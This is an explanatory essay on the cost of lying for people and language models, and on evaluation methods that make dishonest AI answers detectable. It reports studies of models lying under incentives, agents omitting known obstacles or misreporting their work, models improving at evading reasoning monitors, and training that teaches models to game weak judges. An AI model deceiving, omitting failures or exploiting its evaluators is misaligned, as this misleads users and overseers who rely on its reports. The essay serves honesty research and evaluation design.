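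The rule may also apply only to accounts of past events. An earlier study found that people who told the truth about their plans mentioned more specific times than liars did. Kleinberg (2018) closely repeated that study in *The first direct replication on using verbal credibility assessment* and found no difference.

### Details that can be checked

In the verifiability approach, interviewers look for details that they could confirm, such as a card payment, a security camera or a named witness. A liar wants to seem forthcoming, but every such detail could expose him. *Detecting Malingered COVID‐19 Symptoms Using the Verifiability Approach* explains that liars therefore prefer details that are hard to check, and that the method works better when interviewers tell people in advance what they will be looking for. An honest person can easily respond by mentioning a receipt.

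This difference in cost doesn't depend on mental effort. A liar who invents stories easily still risks being caught if he names a witness who never saw him. The used-car dealer who exaggerates mileage faces the same kind of risk.

The meta-analysis *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements* (2021) supports the main prediction that liars give fewer checkable details. The difference was larger for alibis and smaller when people had an incentive to seem credible, which is a concern because real suspects usually have one. The researchers called for larger samples and independent replications.

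Honest people don't always have checkable details to offer. In the statements about the exam theft, trained coders found an average of 8.3 such details in truthful accounts and 3.5 in false ones, but the truthful accounts varied widely, with a standard deviation of 8.7. Someone who really did spend Friday ill in bed, alone, might have no details that an interviewer could check.

Interviewers who already have evidence can use it to test a story. Suppose the manager has seen a photograph of her employee on the beach. If she shows it to him immediately, he can say he felt better by the afternoon and went out. If she first asks about his day, he may say he stayed in bed, and then have to change his story when he sees the photograph. Luke and his colleague Pär Anders Granhag recommend revealing evidence gradually, without accusing the person of lying, and watching whether the story changes. Science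 Focus describes their method in *How to actually catch a liar* and cautions that it isn't perfect. An honest person may also revise a story after remembering something, so a change is a reason to investigate further, not proof of a lie.

Levine and Blair (2018), in *Accurate expert deception detection*, argue that interviewers can be very accurate when they understand the context well enough to judge what someone says and can try to obtain an honest confession. They were defending earlier experiments in which expert interrogators did exceptionally well, results that Vrij and colleagues had dismissed as a product of the experiments' design. Even if the results hold up, they show what experts can do with background knowledge and active questioning, not that strain gives liars away.

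### When few people lie

Researchers usually make half the statements in lie-detection experiments false, a practice that *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) calls ubiquitous. Where lies are rarer, an interviewer using even a fairly accurate method can accuse more honest people than liars.

Suppose an insurer interviews 1,000 people about their claims and 100 of them are lying. The table applies the accuracy rates from three of the studies to these claimants.

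| Method | Liars accused | Honest people accused | Share of the accused who are lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgment (Bond and DePaulo) | 47 of 100 | 351 of 900 | 12% |
| Cognitive approach (Vrij and colleagues) | 67 of 100 | 297 of 900 | 18% |
| Live interviews judged on detail (Verschuere and colleagues) | 67 of 100 | 81 of 900 | 45% |

If 100 of the 1,000 claimants are lying, most of the people accused are honest, even with the best of these methods. An interviewer who believed everyone would catch no liars but would be right about 900 people, compared with 886 using the best method. If only 10 claimants were lying, the best method would catch about 7 of them and accuse 89 honest people.

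Fining people whom the interviewer disbelieves could deter lying, but it would also cost honest people money. Suppose a false claim gains the liar $1,000, and the insurer pays every claim but fines everyone the interviewer disbelieves. With the best method, a liar has a 67% chance of a fine and an honest person a 9% chance, so lying raises the risk by 58 percentage points. The fine would have to exceed about $1,720 to make lying unprofitable, and honest claimants would lose about $155 each on average. With the rates that Vrij and colleagues reported, the fine would have to exceed about $2,940, and honest claimants would lose about $970 each on average. With unaided judgment, the figures would be $12,500 and $4,875. The honest sparrows in the earlier example also lost out when other birds misread their bibs.

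The insurer could do much less harm by using the interviews to decide which claims to check. With the best method, it would ask 148 people for receipts or other proof. It could then catch as many as 67 liars, and the 81 honest people among them would lose some time but could still clear themselves.

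## Does it cost a language model anything to lie?

A language model that gives a false answer may be mistaken. It is dishonest when it asserts something that its other answers or its internal states indicate it represents as false. A model that always says the capital of Australia is Sydney has probably learned the wrong fact. But if it tells most people Canberra and says Sydney only when its instructions reward that answer, then answering Sydney is dishonest.

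*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) distinguishes lying from being mistaken. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), researchers first find out what a model believes, then pressure it to say something else, using more than 1,500 examples. A model that repeats a sincere mistake is inaccurate but honest. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) also counts a falsehood as a lie only if the model demonstrably knows the truth. Its customer-service agents had a business incentive to deceive but were not instructed to. Some lied, at rates that varied widely between models.

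This definition doesn't require a model to have intentions. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) takes a similar approach from biology, where researchers call a bird that feigns injury deceptive without claiming that it intends to deceive.

### Where a cost could come from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If it is asked for the capital of Australia, producing the false answer "Sydney" takes about as much computation as producing the true answer "Canberra", so a model that answers immediately has no equivalent of the short delay people show when they lie.

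A lie could still be costly in other ways. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and lies might need more of it. Dishonest answers might also be more fragile, so that a small change in the question leads the model to tell the truth. A long lie also has to stay consistent. Unlike the man who spent his sick day at the beach, who has to remember what he told his manager, a model can usually refer back to the whole conversation. But it still has to make each new detail fit the earlier ones.

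### Do lies take more reasoning?

In *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026) tested whether lying has a cost for models as it does for people. They gave three models 210 four-option multiple-choice questions and had them play a truth-teller, a liar or a "bullshitter" who answers without regard for the truth. The researchers expected the bullshitter to reason least, since it doesn't need to know the right answer.

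| Model | Extra reasoning when lying | Extra reasoning when disregarding truth | Correct answers when disregarding truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 11% | 10% | 12% |
| GPT-OSS | 104% | 107% | 76% |
| Qwen | 213% | 305% | 41% |

All three models used more reasoning tokens to lie than to tell the truth. Gemma skipped reasoning for 28% of the questions when it played the truth-teller and 6% when it played the liar.

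This looks like the human pattern, but holding back the truth can't be the whole explanation, because disregarding the truth took about as much reasoning as lying, or more. A liar also had to choose among three false options, while only one option was true. Some of the written reasoning was about what the role required, or whether the instruction was a test of the model's safety training. The bullshitter's instructions were contradictory, because the models had to disregard the truth but also think carefully. The models also didn't play this role as intended. GPT-OSS was right 76% of the time, whereas random answers would have been right 25% of the time.

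Even if lying takes more reasoning, this may not deter a model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) gives a price of $40 per million output tokens, so 1,000 extra tokens would cost 4 cents, which the customer would pay. Extra reasoning could deter lying if, for example, training penalised a model for using more tokens.

### Models that reason before choosing

Reasoning could also change whether a model favours deception. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which being honest means giving something up. In one, your manager praises you for a teammate's analysis. You can accept the praise and say nothing, or credit the teammate and lose a raise, which the researchers varied from $1,000 to $100,000. They adapted other dilemmas from the DailyDilemmas collection, including one in which a player can win a video game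 tournament by exploiting a bug.

They tested several sizes of the open models Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Olmo 3, as well as Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The open models either chose an option immediately or first reasoned for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences. Without reasoning, they favoured honesty about 80% of the time, though less strongly when honesty meant giving up more. Reasoning made them more likely to choose honesty, and longer reasoning generally had a larger effect. Gemini 3 Flash also became more honest when it reasoned, but the amount of reasoning made almost no difference.

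Some of the deceptive choices may have been due to the order of the options, since models tended to favour whichever came last. Reasoning reduced this bias. It increased honesty more when the deceptive option was last, but it usually did so when the honest option was last too.

Yuan and colleagues contrast this with people, who they say become less honest when they have time to think. The human evidence is less clear. A meta-analysis by Köbis and colleagues found that people who relied on intuition lied more when no particular person would suffer.

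The experiment also measured what models advise rather than whether they lie. A model that recommends accepting the praise says nothing false itself. Yuan and colleagues chose this measure because it was easier to control, and they acknowledge that it doesn't show what a model would do under pressure.

### Why reasoning might favour honesty

Models may choose honesty because they reason their way to a good argument for it. To test this, Yuan and colleagues cut off Gemma's written reasoning just before it revealed a decision and had another model predict the choice. The predictions were right in 97% of cases that ended in honesty but only 53% of those that ended in deception. The researchers concluded that the content of the reasoning can't fully explain the choice.

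The predictor caught 53% of the deceptive cases and wrongly flagged only 3% of the honest ones, which is better than guessing. With equal numbers of each, about 95% of its predictions of deception would be correct. The written reasoning often showed that deception was coming, but it gave no clear sign in about half of the deceptive cases.

Yuan and colleagues propose that deceptive answers are less stable than honest ones. In their account, honest answers occupy a large region of the model's internal states, while deceptive answers occupy smaller, scattered ones. A disturbance, such as a long stretch of reasoning, would therefore be more likely to move the model from deception to honesty than the other way.

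They reworded the dilemmas, had the models reason again with fresh randomness, and added random noise to the models' internal activity during reasoning. Each change overturned deceptive answers more often than honest ones.

### Is deception really less stable?

Much of this difference could arise simply because honest answers are more common than deceptive ones. Suppose a model answers 100 dilemmas twice, with fresh randomness each time, and is honest 80% of the time. Both sets of answers are generated the same way, so on average as many answers will change from honest to deceptive as from deceptive to honest. If 10 change in each direction, that is half of the 20 deceptive answers but only an eighth of the 80 honest ones.

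In any model that is honest 80% of the time, deceptive answers will therefore change four times as often as honest ones, whatever the model's internal states. The same applies to rewording if the original wording is no different in kind from the new ones. These two tests confirm that the models usually answer honestly, but they don't show that deceptive answers are especially fragile.

The noise test is different because it compares a disturbed model with an undisturbed one. But when the models answered without reasoning, noise had a significant effect in only one model, on one set of dilemmas. Yuan and colleagues suggest that noise has to build up over many steps to matter. But if it mainly changes the course of the reasoning, it may act much like fresh randomness.

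Another of their tests avoids the problem. They took a model's internal states at the end of two lines of reasoning that had led to the same choice, and gradually blended one into the other. If deceptive answers occupy scattered regions, the model should sometimes switch away from the deceptive choice partway through the blend. For pairs of honest answers, the choice always stayed the same in the four models for which they report results. For pairs of deceptive answers, it stayed the same 84% of the time in a mid-sized Gemma and 50% of the time in Olmo, but always did in a small Gemma and a small Qwen. Adding noise also produced a gap between honest and deceptive answers in the two small models, though a smaller one. This is better evidence for their account, but the strength of the effect depends heavily on the model.

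Deceptive answers may also come mostly from dilemmas where the model is nearly undecided. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen (2026) found that superficial rewording changed 7.5% of models' moral judgments, about as often as their answers changed when the same question was repeated. The changes were concentrated in ambiguous cases. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) therefore measures how many of a model's choices start out close to 50/50 before interpreting how often they change.

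Gemma's confidence of more than 90% in its final choices doesn't rule this out, because it came after one line of reasoning. A different line of reasoning could have made Gemma just as confident in the opposite choice.

The imbalance also appears outside deception. In *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026), nine models judged whether sentences were fair. When the researchers varied the wording, most models switched from "unfair" to "fair" more often than the reverse.

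### Better reasoners that mislead more

Taylor and Bergen's results seem to point the other way. They had 18 models play simple games for points against another player. In one game, Matching Pennies, the model wins if both players choose the same option, and its opponent wins if they choose differently. The model chooses first, in secret, and then sends its opponent a message. If it has chosen A, it can claim to have chosen B, so that a trusting opponent picks A. The instructions did not mention deception.

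All 18 models misrepresented their choice in at least some conditions. Eleven did so significantly more often in Matching Pennies than in a game where nobody could win anything. Eleven also did so more often when the opponent had yet to choose than when the message came too late to matter. Reminding the models that lying is morally wrong significantly reduced misrepresentation in eight.

Models that did better on two reasoning tests tended to increase their misrepresentation more when it could be advantageous. The correlation was between 0.5 and 0.6 in four of six comparisons. Versions of Qwen and Mistral trained to reason also misled more than their ordinary counterparts, but their training may have differed in other ways too.

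Even the most misleading models misrepresented their choice only about half the time. At that rate an opponent learns nothing from their messages, which is what the theory of cheap talk predicts when one player's gain is the other's loss. If a model lied every time, its opponent could reverse each message and learn as much as from a model that never lied.

Taylor and Bergen's findings are compatible with those of Yuan and colleagues. Yuan's team asked the same models for advice on moral dilemmas, with and without reasoning, while Taylor and Bergen compared different models in games where the aim was to win points. Reasoning may help a model find the answer its training and instructions favour, which is usually honesty in a moral dilemma but can be a bluff in a competitive game.

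Taylor and Bergen also found that four reasoning models wrote more before sending misleading messages than before truthful ones. This fits the idea that lying takes extra reasoning, but the models may instead have needed the extra reasoning to discover that lying could benefit them.

### Lies worked out inside the model

A model can prepare a lie without writing out its reasoning. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) examined the internal states of Llama 3.1, a small open model, while it followed instructions to lie. When they told it to lie about the capital of Australia, candidates such as "Sydney" and "Melbourne" appeared in those states before it had written anything, as it processed the few formatting markers between the question and its answer.

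To test whether this activity mattered, the researchers switched off parts of the model at the markers. The model then lied less well and often told the truth instead. They didn't find the same use of the markers when the model answered truthfully. They also switched off 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, which carry information between tokens. When told to lie on questions it could normally answer correctly, the model then gave false answers about as rarely as when it answered honestly.

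Lying did involve extra internal work in this model. But the model has to process the markers anyway, so the work adds nothing to the time or price of the answer. Someone with access to the model's internal states might detect a trace of this work, but the work itself could not deter the lie.

The trace may not be specific to lying, though. The model had to combine an extra instruction with the question when it lied, but not when it told the truth. Following any other unusual instruction might activate some of the same components. A model that lies without being told to might also leave a different trace.

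More complicated deceptions might still need written reasoning. OpenAI said that its GPT-6 Astra model could not yet consistently disguise its reasoning on harder problems, but was getting better at it (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*). The next version was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to OpenAI's safety report, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

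AI agents can already state simple falsehoods without any warning. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents post messages on behalf of employees while keeping some information confidential. One agent, posting as Alice, claimed that she had already sent a colleague her reason for something. She hadn't. The agent's written reasoning never acknowledged that the claim was false, so it is hard to tell whether the agent lied or made a mistake.

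Another agent did acknowledge in its reasoning that a statement was false, but then played this down and concluded that "it's not a lie". Here the extra reasoning produced an excuse rather than leading the agent back to honesty.

### Falsehoods that need no invention

Lying should take least effort when a model has learned the false answer in training. If a company trains a customer-service model on thousands of conversations in which the agent says a product has no known faults, the model may come to give that answer as readily as the company's opening hours. The model is mistaken if it has come to represent the claim as true, but it is being dishonest with customers if it still lists the faults when an engineer asks. In that case, it can lie without inventing anything and perhaps without overcoming a habit of honesty.

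Similarly, Morales and colleagues note that the models they tested had training that favours honesty, and may have needed extra reasoning to go against it. They warn that a model without such training might lie without any extra reasoning.

An agent can also mislead by omission, which can take fewer tokens than being honest. Suppose an agent has to update a company's sales figures but can't find the file for March, so it estimates that month. An honest report would say that the figures are up to date except for March, which is an estimate. A misleading one would say only that the figures are up to date. Because the misleading report is shorter, the extra cost of faking in the two-type model is negative, and even a small reward for a report that mentions no problems could make faking worthwhile.

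Some omissions don't meet the definition of dishonesty because the model asserts nothing false. An agent that lists the months it updated but doesn't mention the missing file may say only true things, yet it still deceives a reader who concludes that nothing went wrong. Huan and colleagues found that omissions and falsehoods corresponded to different patterns of internal activity in Llama, so a detector trained on one might miss the other.

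OpenAI has found omissions of this kind in its own tests. In November 2026, it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But in two tests, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The safety report calls these "known obstacles", which suggests that the models had the information and left it out.

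OpenAI had already shelved another version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that it did so partly because, in some tests, the model did not accurately disclose what it had done.

The test results don't show why the new models left the obstacles out. They may have favoured reports that looked successful, or been poor at judging what a user needs to know. OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, which shows that the models were able to report obstacles more often than they had.

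## Which costs could make dishonest AI answers detectable?

A language model can often give a false answer as easily as a true one, so anyone who wants honest answers may have to make false ones more costly. That task falls to an evaluator, a person or program that judges whether a model's output is honest and correct. A cost helps the evaluator only if it falls more heavily on false answers than on true ones, and if the evaluator can see the cost or its effects. Extra written reasoning is a poor sign of dishonesty because models may reason longer when they lie, but they also reason longer when they work honestly on a hard question.

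Evaluators can also create costs during training, when developers reward some answers and so make similar ones more likely. A false answer is costly if it earns less reward than the honest alternative. Developers also monitor models for signs of dishonesty, but no monitoring catches every lie.

### Asking again

An evaluator can ask a model far more questions than a manager could ask an employee about a sick day. Suppose each follow-up question independently has a 20% chance of exposing a false answer. Ten questions would then expose about 89% of false answers (1 − 0.8^10).

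True answers can look suspicious too, for instance because the model gets a detail wrong. If this happens on 2% of questions, asking ten questions will cast doubt on 18% of true answers. The evaluator can avoid most of these mistakes by waiting for a second contradiction, which would still expose 62% of false answers but cast doubt on only 1.6% of true ones.

Those figures are correct only if the questions are independent. A single model's answers are not independent, because the model can make each new answer fit the earlier ones in a conversation, and all its answers come from the same training. Suppose that training has fixed half of its false answers so firmly that no question exposes them, while each question has a 40% chance of exposing any of the others. The first question still exposes 20% of all false answers, but ten questions expose only about 50%, and asking more cannot raise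 the share above 50%.

Repeated sampling, which means asking the same question in several separate conversations, at least keeps the model from seeing its earlier answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Only about one in 365 pairs of random birthday guesses would match, so repetition easily exposes this kind of guess.

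Repeating a question works less well when the model keeps making the same kind of mistake. When asked how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK", the same model answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, but the right answer is 1. An evaluator might notice that the answers varied, but the most common answer would still be wrong.

These were errors rather than lies, but a lie learned in training would be at least as stable. The customer-service model that denies a product's faults would deny them to every customer. The evaluator might do better to pose as an engineer, because the model may still admit the faults to engineers. Rewording the question might also help if, as Yuan and colleagues propose, deceptive answers are less stable than honest ones.

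### Proofs that a computer can check

Evaluators can ask for support that would be hard to provide if the answer were false, as an insurer does when it asks for a receipt. The most reliable support is a mathematical proof in a language such as Lean, where a small program called the kernel checks every step. A false statement has no valid proof, so no amount of effort would let a model produce one. Such a proof is therefore an index of the statement's truth, and is harder to fake than the pitch of a stag's roar.

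In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with the company's model, Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for anyone to judge by reading. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge said he was presenting the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it.

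Anthropic was about to go public when Alpöge found the proof, so it stood to gain from the result. But nobody had to take the company's word for it, because the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof the day after its release. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that Alpöge began working on it in earnest on 6 October and made the breakthrough on 15 November. Two independent checking programs accepted the proof, one in about 3 minutes and the other in about 28.

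A valid proof can still mislead if it proves the wrong statement. Suppose someone asks a model to prove that a program sorts any list of numbers, and the model writes the formal statement "the output is in increasing order". A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this statement, so the kernel would accept the proof even though the program is useless.

noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists two other gaps. A file can add its own axioms, which amounts to assuming something instead of proving it, and it can contain shortcuts that leave part of the argument unchecked. A computer can look for both, but a person has to read the formal statement and decide whether it means what it should.

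In this case the evaluators could check the proof against a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude had not written. Loeffler and Stoll had published it for Mathlib more than a year earlier, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the evaluators used two comparison tools to confirm that the proof established exactly Mathlib's version. They also found that it relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Mint reports that they ran the checks on an inert export of the proof in case the original files contained malicious code.

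A machine-checked proof therefore passes the test, as long as the evaluator controls the statement. The evaluator learns much less from the absence of a proof. A model may give a true answer that it can't prove, and most questions, such as whether an agent found the sales file for March, can't be settled by mathematical proof. Treating every unproved answer as false would penalise honest models, just as demanding a witness penalises someone who spent Friday alone, ill in bed.

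### Making it pay to expose a lie

A model can look for mistakes in another model's argument even when there is no formal proof to check. In debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. The system that convinces the judge wins the reward. Each debater gains by exposing the other's false claims, so lying is costly if lies are easier to expose than to hide.

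Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) show in *Debate is efficient with your time* that the judge may have to read very little. One debater, Alice, writes out every step of a calculation. Her opponent, Bob, either accepts the calculation or points to one faulty step, and the judge checks only that step. If the calculation has about a million steps (2^20), the judge reads 20 bits to identify the step Bob chose and 3 more for its result and two inputs.

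Alice loses if even one step is wrong, so hiding an error in a long calculation doesn't help her. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this method works for every problem that an efficient debate can settle. Doubling the size of the problem adds only a fixed number of bits to what the judge reads. But the theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the faulty step.

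### Flaws that nobody can find

A real opponent might know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. Suppose that *x* is the product of two very large primes and Alice claims that *x* is prime. She and her opponent, Bob, can both quickly find out that she is wrong by using a standard test. Alice then divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of *x* into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor of *x*. Exactly one of these ten claims is false, but Bob would have to factor *x* to find out which, and no publicly known method is fast enough for very large numbers.

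If Bob can challenge only one range, nine times out of ten he picks one without a factor. Alice's claim about that range is true, so she wins the debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues call this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), and note that it arose in earlier experiments without anyone designing it. One solution is to make Alice write out an argument complete enough for a person to check, but that gives up much of the efficiency of debate.

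They propose a different game, in which Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. He gives each of Alice's claims a probability of being true. Alice then picks a claim and says whether his probability is too high or too low, and earns a reward only if she is right.

In the example, Bob gives each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 the nine times out of ten that the claim is true and loses 0.9 the one time it is false, so on average she gains nothing. Neither debater could locate the flaw in her argument, which made it hard to refute and also prevents her from finding a mistake in Bob's probabilities.

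Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can, on average, match any dishonest Alice without much more computing power than she has. This holds only if she makes few claims in each round, because their bound on Bob's computation grows roughly eightfold with each additional claim.

The game also puts a burden on honest debaters, because Bob can defeat a true argument by casting a little doubt on each of many claims. An honest Alice is sure of winning only if her argument is stable. If each supporting claim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability *ρε* of changing, where *ρ* is a fairly small number. (An earlier version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly, and a version from July 2026 corrects it.)

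For example, suppose that two-thirds of studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to change the majority verdict, so *ρ* is 4. In an argument that fails if any one of 100 claims is false, *ρ* is 100, and a 1% doubt about each claim can add up to complete doubt about the conclusion. Alice may lose with such an argument even if it is correct, because the judge can't distinguish it from an obfuscated one.

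### Debates with real judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58%. Accuracy didn't improve when a single model argued for one answer, which was sometimes false.

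At 58% accuracy, a debater arguing for a falsehood would win 42% of the time. If a win is worth 1 point, honesty gains the debater only about 0.15 points on average, and a model with a larger incentive to lie would still lie. The debaters in this experiment were not trained to debate. Training might widen the gap, or it might teach them to exploit the judges. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports another experiment, in which people sided with a debater who used a biased argument 121 times out of 196.

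Weaker AI models were less reliable judges than these percentages for people might suggest. In some of Carro and colleagues' tests, the models were often right before the debate, but the debate didn't consistently help them. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, possibly by chance. Combining several people's judgments in a weighted vote raised accuracy to 65%, but no way of combining AI judgments improved accuracy significantly. Votes from several models may share the same mistakes, just as repeated answers from one model may.

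In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a critic agree or disagree with another model's solution to a programming or logic problem. Their results suggest that debate helps an AI judge when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of merely summarising them. Both conditions were met in the three of five model pairings where judges benefited. One critique helped about as much as a longer exchange.

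This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairings. But where critics helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many of the right ones as before, so the added penalty fell almost entirely on false answers.

Training is a harder test, because a model can learn which mistakes its judge makes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems and used a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Each reward was the average of eight votes from the same judge, so averaging couldn't remove the judge's systematic errors.

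The judge stayed reliable much longer with a critic that received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic, and did not decline afterward. Training with a program that had the right answers reached 77.3%.

In early runs the critic also cheated by writing longer and longer critiques. It won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long texts, so it must often have beaten correct solutions. Limiting critiques to 150 words solved this, but left the critic less room to explain a real error.

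### What checkable answers cost honest models

Developers can also train a model to write solutions that a weaker model can check. In a prover-verifier game, a helpful prover writes correct solutions, a "sneaky" prover writes convincing wrong ones, and a verifier learns to tell them apart. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) calls a prover verifiable if its solutions are always correct and convincing, and no sneaky prover from the same family of models can fool the verifier. This is an honest equilibrium, but the definition doesn't rule out a more capable sneaky prover from another family fooling the verifier.

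Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, point out that models trained to give checkable answers are less accurate than models trained only to be correct. In signalling theory, this "legibility tax" is an equilibrium cost, which honest answers incur, and it doesn't deter lying. Kim and Lee propose to avoid it by training one model to find the answer and another to translate the solution into a checkable form without changing the answer.

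### Making guesses expensive

When the evaluator knows the right answers, as in most tests of factual knowledge, it can simply penalise wrong ones. Suppose a model earns 1 point for a right answer, loses *c* points for a wrong one and gets nothing for "I don't know". If its confidence in an answer, meaning the probability that the answer is right, is *p*, it can expect to score

*p* − (1 − *p*)*c*.

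This is above zero when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). To make guessing pay only above a confidence of *t*, the evaluator sets *c*/(1 + *c*) equal to *t*, which gives

*c* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

Kalai and colleagues propose this penalty and want test instructions to state the threshold. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. Their paper gives 2 points for 75%, which is a mistake. The table shows the expected score for answering at different levels of confidence.

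| Confidence | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −7.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −3.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, even a wild guess scores better on average than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know". The penalty meets the honesty condition because it is the same for every model, but less confident models are likely to incur it more often. Honest models also lose points to it. With a penalty of 9, a model that is 95% confident still scores better on average by answering, but its expected loss from penalties is 0.45 points.

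Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, penalizes wrong answers in its AA-Omniscience test. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* explains that a model scores zero if it gives as many wrong answers as right ones. Answering therefore improves the score when a model is more than 50% confident.

In November 2025, when Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* test was new, only four of 40 models scored above zero on its scale from −100 to 100, so most gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones. The best score was 13. GPT-6 Astra has since reached 44, according to the test's page.

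The firm also reports how often a model gives a wrong answer, instead of declining, on the questions it doesn't get right. This rate doesn't show how many wrong answers a model gives in total. If one model gets 80 of 100 questions right and answers 10 of the other 20 wrongly, its rate is 50%. A model that gets 20 right and answers 8 of the other 80 wrongly has a rate of 10%, though it gives nearly as many wrong answers. Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model. Not every wrong answer is dishonest, so the penalty also falls on sincere mistakes.

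### When the evaluator makes mistakes

Penalties are harder to set when the evaluator doesn't know the right answer, because it may reject some true answers, as sparrows may misread an honest bib. If the penalty is 9 and the evaluator rejects 10% of true answers, a model that is certain of the truth scores 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 points on average by answering, the same as for saying "I don't know". In general, answering truthfully scores better than "I don't know" only if the evaluator rejects less than 1 − *t* of true answers.

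A model that knows its answer is false still gains by giving it if the evaluator accepts more than a share *t* of such lies. With a penalty of 1, a lie that passes 60% of the time earns an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points, more than an honest "I don't know". Raising the penalty to 9 removes the gain from this lie, but true answers then also earn nothing on average if the evaluator rejects 10% of them. Only a more accurate evaluator can both deter more lies and reward more true answers.

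Training can make matters worse by teaching a model which lies go unnoticed. Suppose half of its lies are clumsy ones that the evaluator catches 90% of the time, and the other half are smooth ones that it catches 10% of the time. At a penalty of 1, a clumsy lie loses 0.8 points on average and a smooth one gains 0.8, so training removes the clumsy lies and makes the smooth ones more common. The share of lies the evaluator catches falls from half to a tenth, and the model appears to have become more honest. Kenton and colleagues saw the same process with wrong solutions when they trained their model without a critic.

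### Paying models to confess

OpenAI has tried rewarding admissions instead of only penalising lies. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a separate confession after its main answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, reports whether it followed them, and notes any uncertainties. A separate model rewards the confession only for honesty and completeness, and nothing in the confession affects the reward for the main answer.

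Suppose a model has cheated on a task and earned 1 point for it. A judge then awards another point to 90% of honest confessions and 50% of false denials. Confessing brings the expected total to 1.9 points, and denying brings it to 1.5. If confessing meant losing the original point, the expected total for a confession would fall to 0.9, and the model would do better to deny cheating.

The judge can therefore be quite easy to fool, as long as honest confessions succeed more often than false denials. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, expect that they usually will, because a model that has cheated can point to the evidence. Checking one admitted fault is easier for the judge than searching a whole answer for hidden ones.

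One test of this used a judge that was bad at counting words. In one task, the model had to write a letter that alternated sentences of 12 and 18 words. It labelled the sentences "(12)" and "(18)" although their real lengths were different, but its confession reported that it had not met the requirement. During training, the judge became worse at spotting such failures in the main answers. The same judge scored the confessions, yet they became more accurate, and by the end they disclosed nearly all of the model's failures.

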